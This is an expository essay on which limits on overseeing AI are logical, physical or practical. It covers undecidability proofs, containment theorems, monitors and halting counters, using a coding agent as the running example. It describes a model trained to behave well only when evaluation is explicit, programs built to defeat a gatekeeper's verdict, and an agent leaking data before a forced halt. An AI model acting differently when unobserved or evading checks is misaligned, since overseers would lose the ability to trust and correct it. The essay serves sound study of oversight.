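# Logical, physical and practical limits on overseeing AI: how to tell which kind a claim rests on

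## What overseeing an AI involves, and three meanings of "cannot"

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding out whether it behaves acceptably and being able to act on the answer in time. The overseer may be, for example, a programmer who reads what a chatbot wrote, a filter that blocks certain requests, or a regulator that asks for test results. As AI systems have taken on longer and harder tasks, some researchers have come to argue that nobody will be able to oversee the most advanced ones.

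Some arguments for that conclusion rest on theorems about what any computer can work out, others on how quickly signals travel and people react, and many on the money and expert time that checking takes. "Cannot" is a natural word in all these cases, but a theorem and a staff shortage are very different obstacles. A reader judging the claim has to know which kind of obstacle it rests on and what exactly the overseer has to do.

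### Four tasks, and one coding agent

Overseeing an AI can be divided into four tasks: certifying the system before use, monitoring it while it runs, judging its outputs, and stopping or correcting it. A coding agent is a convenient example because it requires all four. It is a language model with access to programming tools, so it can read code, edit files, run commands and submit finished changes with little help. Suppose a firm is considering letting one work on its payment software.

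Before the agent gets access, somebody has to certify that it will not leak passwords or corrupt the payment records on any task it will be given. Certification is the most ambitious of the oversight tasks because it covers the agent's behaviour on inputs nobody has seen yet. Once the agent is running, a monitor watches its commands and raises an alarm if, for example, one of them opens a connection to an unknown server. The monitor has to judge only the current run, but it must do so quickly. When the agent submits a change of two thousand lines, a reviewer checks whether the code does what the firm asked for and whether it does anything else. Speed matters less in review because the code can wait, but understanding matters more. Finally, somebody must be able to halt the agent, withdraw its passwords and undo what it did. Undoing works well for code, because programmers keep the old versions,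 but not for customer records that have already been sent to a stranger's server.

A firm may be able to do some of these tasks but not others. It may have no way to certify the agent and still have a working off switch, though the switch is of little use if nobody can tell when to press it. An argument that one task cannot be done therefore leaves open how many of the others can.

Some evidence on how people divide the work in practice comes from the AI developer Anthropic, which examined millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent Claude Code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each action, but also interrupt it more often. According to a post on the community site of CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, new users used full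 automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience. These users seem to have moved from judging each step to monitoring the agent and stopping it when needed. It is hard to say whether they oversee it better as a result, because a count of interruptions does not show how many bad actions they missed.

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system should similarly be able to interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something like it.

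### Oversight and control

Writers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. In their usage, control is operational, happens before or during use, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either concerns policy and governance or happens after the event, and it mostly detects failures, repairs them, or gives people reasons to avoid them next time. For example, a sandbox that keeps a coding agent off the internet is control, while an audit of last month's logs is oversight. Manheim and Homewood call the two together "supervision".

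Oversight in the wide sense, finding out plus being able to act, includes most of what Manheim and Homewood call supervision. They also give a reason to use the wide sense, which is that oversight meant to prevent a failure needs some form of control. Their narrower sense is still useful for reading other people's claims. "We cannot control it" may be true of a system whose errors an auditor reliably finds a week later. Finding them that late may be good enough if the errors are easy to reverse, as with some bank fraud, but not if they are irreversible.

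The distinction between control and oversight is not perfectly sharp. One of their examples is an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector's work is a control within the system if we count the inspector as part of it, and oversight if we don't, even though the work itself is the same.

Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as indispensable throughout, and they separate two reasons why a human reviewer misses one. The reviewer may have overlooked the failure, in which case a further review helps, or may lack the understanding needed to recognise that type of failure, in which case another review of the same sort does not. They argue that automatic tests or formal proofs can cover code changes, for example, but that real-time human oversight of them means little, because even the people actively developing a complex system often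 do not understand what a change will do.

### Logical, physical and practical limits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten ordinary statements about what is impossible, which all seem true but for different reasons. For example, nobody can be both a bachelor and married, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. You cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked.

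A logical limit can be proved from the definition of the task, whatever machinery is used, just as the definition of "bachelor" rules out a married one. The standard example in oversight is a program that could take any other program and always report correctly, in finite time, whether that program will ever do some specified harm. An argument that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing shows that no such program can exist.

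A physical limit comes from the laws of nature or from the bodies and machines involved. London and New York are about 5,600 kilometres apart, and light takes about 19 milliseconds to cover that distance, so an overseer in one city cannot learn about an event at a machine in the other any sooner. Other physical limits, such as human reaction time, apply only to a particular overseer. A person who needs a quarter of a second to react cannot veto an action that takes a thousandth of a second. Higher pay would not change this, but replacing the person with a program might.

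A practical limit comes from money, working hours, skill or organisation, and more resources or better tools could in principle remove it. The one-hour flight is an everyday example, since physics allows it. In oversight, suppose the coding agent changes 20,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer reads 400 an hour. Reading each day's output then takes 50 hours. A firm with two reviewers working eight-hour days cannot check it all and would need seven.

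Philosophers draw roughly the same line between logic and nature. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and nomologically possible if the laws of nature allow it. A spaceship travelling at twice the speed of light is logically possible but nomologically impossible. Philosophers disagree about how deep this difference goes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, necessitarians hold that the laws could not have been otherwise (on one version, mass would not be mass if it behaved differently), while contingentists hold that they could. Readers can judge a claim about oversight without settling this dispute. On either view, people learn the laws of nature from observation but prove theorems from axioms alone, so the two kinds of claim need different evidence.

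Another idea from the same literature may be more useful here: one can define many kinds of "cannot" relative to a body of facts that the speaker holds fixed. Hold only the definitions fixed and what remains impossible is logically impossible. Add the laws of nature and the bodies and machines involved, and more becomes impossible. Add this year's budget and staff, and more again. Somebody who says that nobody can oversee a system is always holding something fixed, often without saying what. (Sometimes it is only a rule. "You cannot deploy this without a human reviewer" may be a statement about the law.)

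### "I can't see any way to do that"

People also say "cannot" when they simply see no way to do something, which need not reflect any limit at all. In *On Doing the Impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished a mathematical proof of impossibility from specified axioms from the use of "impossible" to mean "I can't see any way to do that". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had once dismissed a precise understanding of intelligence as impossible. Looking back in the post, reprinted by Read the Sequences, he admits that he had only ever used the word in the second sense. He worries that people do not attempt what seems impossible, and so never acquire the understanding that might make it look merely hard.

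These senses don't correspond exactly to the kinds of limit. Yudkowsky's example of a provable impossibility is a perpetual motion machine made of gears. The proof assumes known physics, so it establishes a physical limit rather than a logical one. "I can't see any way" also isn't the same as a practical limit, because the firm that needs seven reviewers can see a way but lacks the staff.

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy quotes both senses and says he means the proof sense. He thinks the question should come early, because computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before they invest in solving it. In another text that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky stresses that a claim of impossibility covers every method anyone will ever think of, so a single working method refutes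 it. Being unable to see a way cannot establish a claim that broad, but a proof can, for the task as its axioms define it.

### Some vocabulary from computer science

Most of the proofs in this debate come from the theory of computation. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a machine can follow without using judgement. A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, such as "is this number prime?", asked of every whole number, or "will this program ever delete the customer records?", asked of every program. The problem is decidable if some algorithm stops with the right answer in every case, and undecidable if no algorithm does. These terms describe the family as a whole, so even when a problem is undecidable, the answer for one particular program may be easy to find.

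Turing and the logician Alonzo Church obtained the first results of this kind in the 1930s. Turing worked with an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A language or machine is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Almost all programming languages are Turing-complete, including the ones a coding agent writes in. The theorems concern Turing machines, and extending them to all algorithms relies on Church's thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute anything a mechanical procedure can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the conclusion is only as secure as the thesis. The evidence for the thesis is strong, since many independent definitions of computation describe the same class of functions.

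A decidable problem can still take far too long to solve. Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by its worst case, which is the largest number of steps it needs on any input of a given size. Euclid's method for telling whether two numbers share a factor needs at most about five steps per decimal digit, or about 2,000 steps for a pair of 400-digit numbers. Finding the factors of a single number by trying every smaller number as a divisor takes twice as much work with each extra binary digit. At one divisor per second, a number of 60 binary digits would take longer than the age of the universe. Growth of this kind, where each addition to the input multiplies the work, is called exponential.

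The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Theorists count a problem as feasible if it is in P, and call it intractable if it is decidable but every algorithm for it takes a number of steps that grows too fast for large inputs.

NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a machine can check quickly. Suppose a schedule depends on 100 on-or-off choices and must satisfy a long list of rules. A machine can check one proposed schedule quickly, but trying all 2 to the power 100 of them, at a billion a second, would take about 40 trillion years. Many questions about software have this form. If a program that always finishes quickly misbehaves on some input of limited length, that input is a certificate that the program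 is faulty, but nothing guarantees an equally short certificate that no such input exists.

Nearly all theorists believe that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable answers cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity*, the mathematician Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that difficulty is intrinsic to a function, just as uncomputability is. Complexity results therefore count as logical limits, but they are weaker ones because they rule out only fast procedures, and a worst-case result alone does not show how hard typical inputs are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that satisfying a list of logical rules, the textbook hard problem in NP, is often quick to solve on average or in the cases people care about. Difficulty can also depend on the type of machine, since a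 quantum computer could in theory factor numbers in polynomial time.

### Why the kind of limit matters

If the head of security at the firm with the payment software reports that nobody can vouch for the agent's changes, the firm's response should depend on what she means.

She may mean that no algorithm can certify arbitrary programs. Then neither more reviewers nor a faster computer will help, and the sensible response is to change the design, either by confining the agent to a restricted language in which checking is possible or by accepting a change only if it comes with a proof. Perhaps she means that the agent can send money before anyone has time to react. In that case the firm can delay payments, for instance by holding each one for ten minutes, or have a program do the first check. If her two reviewers are swamped, the firm can hire five more or buy better tools, and whether it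 should depends on the cost. If she has run out of ideas, the remedy is research, or at least talking to someone who has different ideas.

A firm that thinks a check is logically impossible, when it only lacks the staff, gives up on oversight it could have paid for. If a theorem rules out the guarantee it wants and the firm blames a lack of staff, it keeps spending money on something it can never get. It may also keep running the agent in the meantime because it assumes the guarantee is nearly ready.

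## How to find out which kind of limit a claim rests on

"Nobody can oversee this coding agent" could be true for several unrelated reasons at the same firm, and the wording doesn't show which one the speaker means. We can find out by writing the claim in full and then asking what would remove the obstacle.

### Writing the claim in full

A complete claim names the system, the property someone wants to establish, and the overseer, including what the overseer can see. It also gives the acceptable error rate, the deadline and the cost. The sentence about the coding agent names only the system. "Nobody" might cover every possible machine or just the firm's two reviewers, and "oversee" might mean anything from reading one change to proving that no future change will leak a password.

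Small differences in these details can reverse the answer. For example, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) concerns systems that keep modifying themselves while a gate accepts or rejects each modification. Suppose the gate is a classifier, a program that sorts modifications into safe and unsafe by their features, and the features of the two groups partly overlap. Then the lower the permitted risk, the smaller the share of safe modifications the gate can accept. If the permitted risk at the n-th modification shrinks like 1/n^p with p greater than 1, the total risk stays finite, but the total benefit is bounded too. This limit doesn't apply to a gate that accepts only modifications it can prove safe, because such a gate takes no risk and still accepts some modifications. Under the paper's assumptions, it is therefore a theorem that no classifier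 can keep the total risk finite in this way while the total benefit grows without bound, but the same claim about all gates is false.

### The questions, in order

Once the claim is complete, the first question is whether unlimited time and computing power would remove the obstacle. If not, either the limit is logical or the overseer lacks evidence that no amount of calculation can supply. If so, the next question is whether a physically possible amount of computing power would be enough to remove it by the deadline. If it would not, either the limit is physical or the problem is intractable and needs more computation than physics allows. If it would, the limit is practical, a matter of money, skill and organisation.

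Suppose the head of security means that no program can read any code the agent might write and always report correctly, in finite time, whether that code will ever send customer data to an outside server. Her claim then rests on a logical limit, and unlimited computing power would not help. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a gatekeeper that may read the code and has no time limit. If a program does send the data, running it for long enough will show this, and the number of steps it took is a certificate that anyone can check. But no system of checkable certificates covers all the programs that never send the data, because a program that hasn't sent it so far might still do so at the next step.

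An outside testing company might instead mean that it cannot tell from the agent's answers to a finite set of test tasks how the agent behaves when nobody is testing it. More computing power does not help here either, this time because the company lacks evidence. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that if models can detect signs of being tested, two models may give identical answers throughout a test and still behave differently outside it. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and to behave differently when the prompt only implied it. The testing company has black-box access, meaning that it sees only inputs and outputs. One can separate this case from a logical limit by asking whether access to the code, weights and internal states could change the answer.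 Such access might change the answer for the testing company, but it could not for Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, who already has the code.

An engineer might object that real computers have finite memory, and claim only that no checker can be right about every program with 200 bits of working memory in any time the firm could wait. A checker with unlimited time could be right about all of them. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it runs for that many steps without sending anything, it has repeated a state and will never send anything. But Pérez-Acle also proves that an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps on some of these programs. For 200 bits (25 bytes), that is about 1.6 × 10^60 steps, which would take about 5 × 10^34 years on a machine that does a billion billion steps a second. The engineer's claim is a mixed case because it rests on both a proof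 of how fast the number of steps grows and a physical limit on how many steps a machine can do in the time available.

The operations team might claim that no human monitor can approve each payment order before it leaves, because the software sends an order five milliseconds after creating it. A person with unlimited time could approve every order, but human reaction time is a quarter of a second, fifty times as long as the software allows, so the limit is physical.

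Finally, the two reviewers may mean that they cannot read the agent's 20,000 lines a day. A larger team could, so this limit is practical.

### What the claim holds fixed

The last step is to ask which of the conditions the claim assumes could be changed. A limit can be real for the task as stated and still disappear when the firm changes the agent's design or speed, or the overseer's access.

| What nobody can do | Ground | What the speaker holds fixed | What the firm could choose instead |
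|---|---|---|---|
| Judge all code the agent might write, from the code alone | Logical | An unrestricted language and a verdict on every program | A restricted language, or a rule that code must come with a proof |
| Infer untested behaviour from test answers | Missing evidence | Black-box access | Access to weights, internal states and records of real use |
| Be right about every 200-bit program in usable time | Intractable, with a physical ceiling | No errors and no abstentions | A checker that may answer "don't know" |
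| Approve each payment within five milliseconds | Physical | A human overseer and the software's speed | A delay, or a program that checks first |
| Read 20,000 lines a day with two reviewers | Practical | Staff, tools and the agent's pace | More reviewers, better tools or a slower agent |

For the logical case, Pérez-Acle suggests three questions for checking whether the theorems apply to a system. Does the agent submit code in a Turing-complete language with no fixed limit on running time? Does the rule concern what the code visibly does, rather than how its text reads? Must a machine be able to check the evidence behind every verdict? If the firm can change any of these answers to "no", the theorems in their original form no longer apply. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, changes the first answer by capping the computation in each transaction. The firm could change the second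 by banning any code that imports a networking library, because a program can detect the import by reading the text.

Such changes have drawbacks. eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, uses a conservative checker, which never approves an unsafe program but refuses some safe ones. To see how many safe programs a crude check of this type can refuse, Pérez-Acle ran one on every toy machine with three, four or five states. The check accepted a machine only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. It never accepted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it accepted fell from 71.9% at three states to 47.3% at five. Exact checking is possible for machines this small, so the check refused safe machines because it was crude, and a better one could accept some of them.

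### Four common errors

**From "not every program" to "no program".** Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. To apply this to a superintelligent machine, they assume that the machine can simulate any Turing machine and may receive any input a Turing machine could run on. They also grant that people do verify restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release for the study, *Computer Scientists* (2021), reports that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would produce harm. It also reports that "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". This is a much broader claim because it covers every method and moves from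 predicting harm to controlling the machine.

This error usually shows in the wording, when "arbitrary", "in general" or "every" appears in the theorem but is missing from the conclusion. *Solving the Unsolvable* (Vardi, 2011), an editorial in a computing magazine, gives a counterexample. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop, yet a tool called Terminator can do so for many real programs, and it has found subtle errors in Microsoft software. Vardi's explanation is that most real programs that stop do so for fairly simple reasons, because programmers almost never think of deep ones.

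**From "no perfect guarantee" to "no useful oversight".** Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs do. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for university teaching, concludes that the guarantees of automated code review and of AI verification "can never be total". That is correct, and it is a good reply to a vendor who promises certainty, but it does not follow that the tools are useless. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a trial run of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, 16 steps missed 2.9% and 32 steps missed 0.2%. Trial runs of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the length of the program.

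These figures are reassuring about accidents, though random programs are a poor stand-in for payment software. They are much less reassuring about an agent that is trying to get past the check. Pérez-Acle also built, for each of eight gatekeepers, a program that gets the gatekeeper's verdict on it and then does the opposite. The seven gatekeepers that answered without running the program for its full time limit were wrong about it at every limit tried. The sign of this error is an argument that starts from "guarantee", "certify" or "100%" and reaches a conclusion that mentions no error rate.

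**From "not at this speed" to "never".** A text makes this mistake when its premises give a rate or a delay but its conclusion gives no deadline. One example is the argument that nobody can check an agent's code because the agent writes it faster than anyone can check it. This follows only if the code has to go live as fast as the agent writes it. A theorem can be misread in the same way. For programs with a time limit, Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct check can be much faster, in the worst case, than running the program for the whole limit. If the limit is an hour, the firm may have to run each program in a sandbox for an hour on the input in question, but it will then have its answer.

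The lack of a known method does not show that no method exists. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and leaks a password if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but they have neither proved nor refuted the conjecture. Nobody can certify the program today, but a proof of the conjecture would show that it is safe, so the limit comes from the current state of mathematical knowledge. Words such as "yet", "current" and "existing approaches" often mark a claim of this type, as does a list of failed attempts instead of a proof.

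Some authors state which kind of limit they mean. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes the limits of verification as "not merely practical, but fundamental" and independent of computing resources. It rests this claim on a theorem that every fixed, sound verification system has a threshold of complexity above which it cannot certify cases, even when they comply with the policy. Complexity here is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces the case. This is a logical limit, but the threshold is specific to each system. Another verifier may be able to certify a case that the first cannot, and the theorem does not identify any case that no verifier can certify.

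### A survey of impossibility theorems

In a 2021 survey, Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy sorted impossibility theorems that bear on AI into five classes by how the impossibility arises: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability. These classes don't match the division into logical, physical and practical limits, because the procedure above sorts limits by what would remove them.

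Claims that rest on deduction are the easiest to classify. They derive a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists, as the halting theorem does, so they are logical limits. Claims that rest on intractability are mixed. The lower bound on the computation required is logical, but it stops an overseer only when real cases are large enough to exceed a physical limit or a budget.

Indistinguishability means that two situations look the same to the overseer but call for different answers, which is the problem the testing company faces. The theorem is a matter of logic, but it assumes the overseer's access is fixed, and that access may be poor for a reason as mundane as a contract.

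Induction draws conclusions about unseen cases from a finite number of seen ones. The kind of limit on such a conclusion depends on the error rate claimed. If the agent has completed 3,000 tasks without a leak, that record cannot prove that it will never leak, which is a logical limit. But if the tasks are independent and future ones resemble them, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about one task in a thousand leads to a leak. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tasks without a leak, which is a practical limit.

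Tradeoffs, where improving one desirable quantity must worsen another, don't all rest on the same kind of limit. The classifier that must give up good modifications to reduce risk faces a proven tradeoff. A manager who divides reviewers' hours between two projects also faces a tradeoff, but a bigger budget would ease it.

The mapping fails most plainly in the other direction. The survey collects theorems, so it has no class for a monitor that reacts slowly or a firm with too few reviewers, and anyone who used it as a complete list of obstacles would miss both. Brcic and Yampolskiy also found that some of the theorems are too specific or carry implicit assumptions that limit their application. They conclude that the deductive class rules out 100% guarantees of security. This is a narrower claim than "AI cannot be overseen", and it leaves open how close to 100% an overseer can get.

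## Undecidability: what the proofs show and which systems they cover

Proofs that an AI safety check is undecidable usually go back to Turing's work on the halting problem. The problem is to tell, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input or run forever. No algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. Whether a program stops may matter little for safety, but anyone with a perfect checker for whether a program will ever leak a password could use it to solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

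### Why no program solves the halting problem

A program is a finite text, so one program can take another as its input, as a virus scanner does, and a program can even take its own text. Suppose somebody has written a program called Halts. Given any program P and any input I, Halts always finishes, and it answers "yes" if P stops on I and "no" if P runs forever. With Halts available, it is easy to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and does the following:

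1. It runs Halts to find out whether P stops when P receives its own text as input.
2. If Halts answers "yes", Contrary enters an endless loop.
3. If Halts answers "no", Contrary stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halts answers that it will stop, and it stops if Halts answers that it will run forever. Halts must give one of these answers, because we assumed that it always finishes, and either answer is wrong. The only doubtful step in the construction was the assumption that Halts exists, so that assumption is false.

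The proof assumes nothing about how Halts works, so it covers a neural network running on a computer as well as a hand-written analyser. Randomness does not help either. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that flips coins and is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program could be turned into a deterministic checker that is always right.

The proof shows that every candidate checker gets some program wrong, but not that they all get the same program wrong. A programmer could add a line to Halts that handles Contrary correctly, but the new version would fail on a new Contrary built around it.

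If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does. But no procedure can confirm every case in which a program runs forever. If one could, we could run it alongside the program, wait for either to finish, and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to other properties of what programs compute, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an agent ever takes an action outside its allowed set. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which anyone can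 measure.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Suppose a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let Q be some program that has the property. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, we write a program R that runs T on I, discards the result, and then does whatever Q would do with R's own input. If T stops, R computes exactly what Q computes, so it has the property. If T never stops, R loops forever on every input, so it lacks the property. A perfect checker for the property, applied to R, would therefore determine whether T stops on I.

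### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues use the same device. They define a function Harm(R, D), which decides whether running program R on input D will harm humans, and a function Control(R, D), which lets R run only if Harm classifies it as harmless. Then they construct a program called HaltHarm, which runs a program T on an input I and then calls HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and finishes in finite time. Running T alone cannot hurt anyone, because a Turing machine has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise never reaches HarmHumans. An algorithm that computed Harm for HaltHarm would also determine whether T halts on I, which no algorithm can do for every program and input.

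In this proof, harm is a single labelled routine, so what counts as harm is not in dispute. The difficulty of defining harm in the real world adds to the problem of undecidability.

The theorem concerns programs in general. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine on any input. They also assume that the machine's language contains at least one explicit operation that harms humans, and they conclude that containment is incomputable. They define a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A sealed box that never lets the machine act would therefore not count as containment, even though it would prevent the harm. The result does not rule out a strategy that blocks everything harmful along with some harmless actions.

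In the 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues follow this conclusion immediately with an illustration. In the 2021 article, they call what they rule out "total containment" and add that approximate solutions exist for other problems of this kind, so that in the best case an overseer would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This is a large concession, because it means the theorem doesn't rule out oversight that allows one mistake in a million. But an error rate depends on which programs are being checked, and a checker that is nearly always right about ordinary programs may do badly on programs written to fool it.

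### What the theorems assume

The checker in these theorems has to be right about every program, but the firm with the payment software wants to know about only one agent. Undecidability does not arise for a single program with a single input, because one of two trivial programs, "print yes" or "print no", gives the right answer, though the firm still has to find out which.

Undecidability can still apply to a single fixed system if its inputs can be programs, though. An interpreter is one program, but asking what it will do on every possible input amounts to asking about every program it could run. The assumption that a system can simulate any Turing machine therefore supports an undecidability claim if the system will run whatever program its input contains, but supports much less if the system is merely able to, as any laptop is. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent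 solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. The halting theorem alone does not establish this for any particular model, since a machine able to run every program may in fact run only one simple, predictable program.

The theorems also assume unlimited time and memory. Real computers have limited amounts of both, but the example of programs with 200 bits of memory shows that these limits help little in practice.

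The theorems also apply only to questions about a program's behaviour. They don't cover rules about its code, such as a ban on some library, or an overseer who intercepts actions instead of predicting them. In the model that Alfonseca and colleagues use, harm is one labelled operation, so a supervisor could run any program in a sandbox and block that operation whenever it came up, without predicting whether it would. Real harm isn't labelled in this way. For example, an agent might move money in twenty small steps, each of which looks like a normal payment. A monitor would then struggle to recognise the harm in time, which is a serious problem but has little to do with the halting problem.

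Finally, the theorems apply to a checker that makes no errors and never answers "don't know". Compilers and virus scanners routinely drop one of these two requirements.

### One response, and an agent with tools

Suppose a language model receives a prompt and returns at most a thousand words. The network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word or word fragment, so the whole response takes a bounded number of steps. Melo and colleagues point out that if the input has a fixed length of L bits, one could run the network on all 2^L inputs and check each output. Whether the model always gives acceptable answers is then decidable, provided some program can judge a single answer. But no one could carry out this check in practice, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments and prompts of 1,000 fragments there are about 10^4,699 prompts.

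An agent calls the model repeatedly, and between calls it runs tools and saves and rereads notes. Each call is bounded, but the loop around the calls may not be. Melo and colleagues note that even ordinary text generation is guaranteed to stop only because the software cuts it off after a set number of steps, and that an outer loop removes this guarantee. They also mention a technique that makes reasoning models think longer by suppressing the signal to finish and adding the word "Wait". If the agent can write and run programs, and its storage can grow, the system as a whole can carry out any computation.

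| Condition of the theorems | One bounded response | Agent with tools and growing memory |
|---|---|---|
| Any program may turn up | No, the network is fixed | Yes, if it may run whatever code it writes or receives |
| Unlimited time and memory | No | Close enough, unless somebody sets a limit |
| The question concerns behaviour | Only if the response is code, or something else that acts later | Usually |
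| No errors and no abstentions | The overseer decides | The overseer decides |

Limiting the length of a response bounds what the model does, but not how long a program it writes can run. If a thirty-line response is a program that will run without a time limit, an overseer who wants to know what it will ever do faces the halting problem again. The firm's reviewers are in this position with every change the coding agent submits.

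### Verifying particular programs

In February 2021, the month after the article's journal publication, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. The reply accepts the theorem but disputes the press's interpretation of it. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict, and engineers have formally verified much larger programs, including an operating system. The important question is whether developers can verify the particular program they intend to run, and they can write it to make verification easier.

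CSER also disputes the extra assumption that a very capable AI system must be able to run any program. A system could be "engineered to not execute arbitrary subroutines", and this does not seem to prevent it from being very capable, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also simulate any Turing machine, yet nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

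I think this is right about the logic and rather optimistic about the engineering.

The examples of successful verification are programs that people wrote by hand and structured themselves. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, which nobody chose to be readable. Much of a coding agent's usefulness also comes from running code that nobody has seen before, so a firm that forbids this makes the agent less useful. CSER does not say how much a system could still do under such a restriction. The reply also concedes that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, because complex programs have unintended consequences.

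### Building systems that must stop

Melo and colleagues draw a similar lesson. They argue that developers should build AI systems from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, rather than try to verify an arbitrary system. They care most about halting.

For a single model call, they propose a filter in which a judge function takes the input and the output and returns true or false. If it returns false, the system replaces the output with a harmless dummy answer. Every output that leaves the system has then passed the judge, whatever the network does inside. This works for any model that always finishes, but it requires extra computation and makes some answers useless. For an agent, they add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps, and no input can move it out of that state.

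Melo and colleagues also suggest a softer version, in which the system's utility is the reward for the state it reaches minus a penalty that grows with time. Past some point the penalty exceeds any possible reward, so a system that maximises this utility will stop. But this works only if the system maximises the function its designers wrote down, and whether a trained system pursues its stated objective is the question they set out to answer. The counter works from outside the system, so it doesn't depend on what the system maximises.

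Their claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable is not true in general, as a counterexample from Pérez-Acle shows. Take a program that receives a number n, runs some machine T for n steps, and outputs 1 if T has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program always finishes, but it outputs 0 on every input exactly when T never stops, so no algorithm can decide, for all programs of this type, whether they always output 0. A step limit fixed in advance does help, because a program that must stop within, say, a million steps can read only a limited amount of input, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

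A finite number of cases may still be far too many to check. Melo and colleagues would like the number to be around 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000. Checking 2^80 cases at a billion billion a second would take two weeks.

They acknowledge that a system that halts need not be aligned. The coding agent, for example, could send the customer records to a stranger in its first ten seconds and then halt on schedule. They also say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. A judge that sees one output at a time may miss harm that builds up over several outputs, each acceptable on its own.

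### What a checker can confirm

Most overseers don't need a yes-or-no verdict on every program. Evidence in some cases may be enough, and Pérez-Acle works out which rules allow this. He calls a group of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms every program in the group and never confirms one outside it. The procedure may run forever on programs outside the group.

An overseer can confirm that a program has violated a prohibition, such as a ban on sending customer data to an outside server, but not that it will always comply, because a program that has obeyed the rule so far may break it at its next step.

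For other rules, finite observation cannot always confirm even a violation. Suppose the rule is confidentiality, meaning that a program must publish the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives. A program might publish 0 when it gets the first secret, but when it gets the second, run some machine T and publish 0 only if T stops. If T never stops, the published records differ and the program leaks. No finite observation can establish this in every case, because a run that will never publish looks just like a slow one. Observation also cannot confirm either compliance with or violation of a duty to answer every request eventually, since a later request may go unanswered and a pending one may still be answered.

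In general, a category of visible behaviour is confirmable when a finite record can show that a program's behaviour belongs to it, nothing the program does later can undo that, and a machine can list the possible records. Pérez-Acle uses this result to advise people who write rules to ask for something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Evidence can confirm compliance with such a rule. In this example, it confirms only that the program published the statement, and the firm still has to decide how much to rely on the statement.

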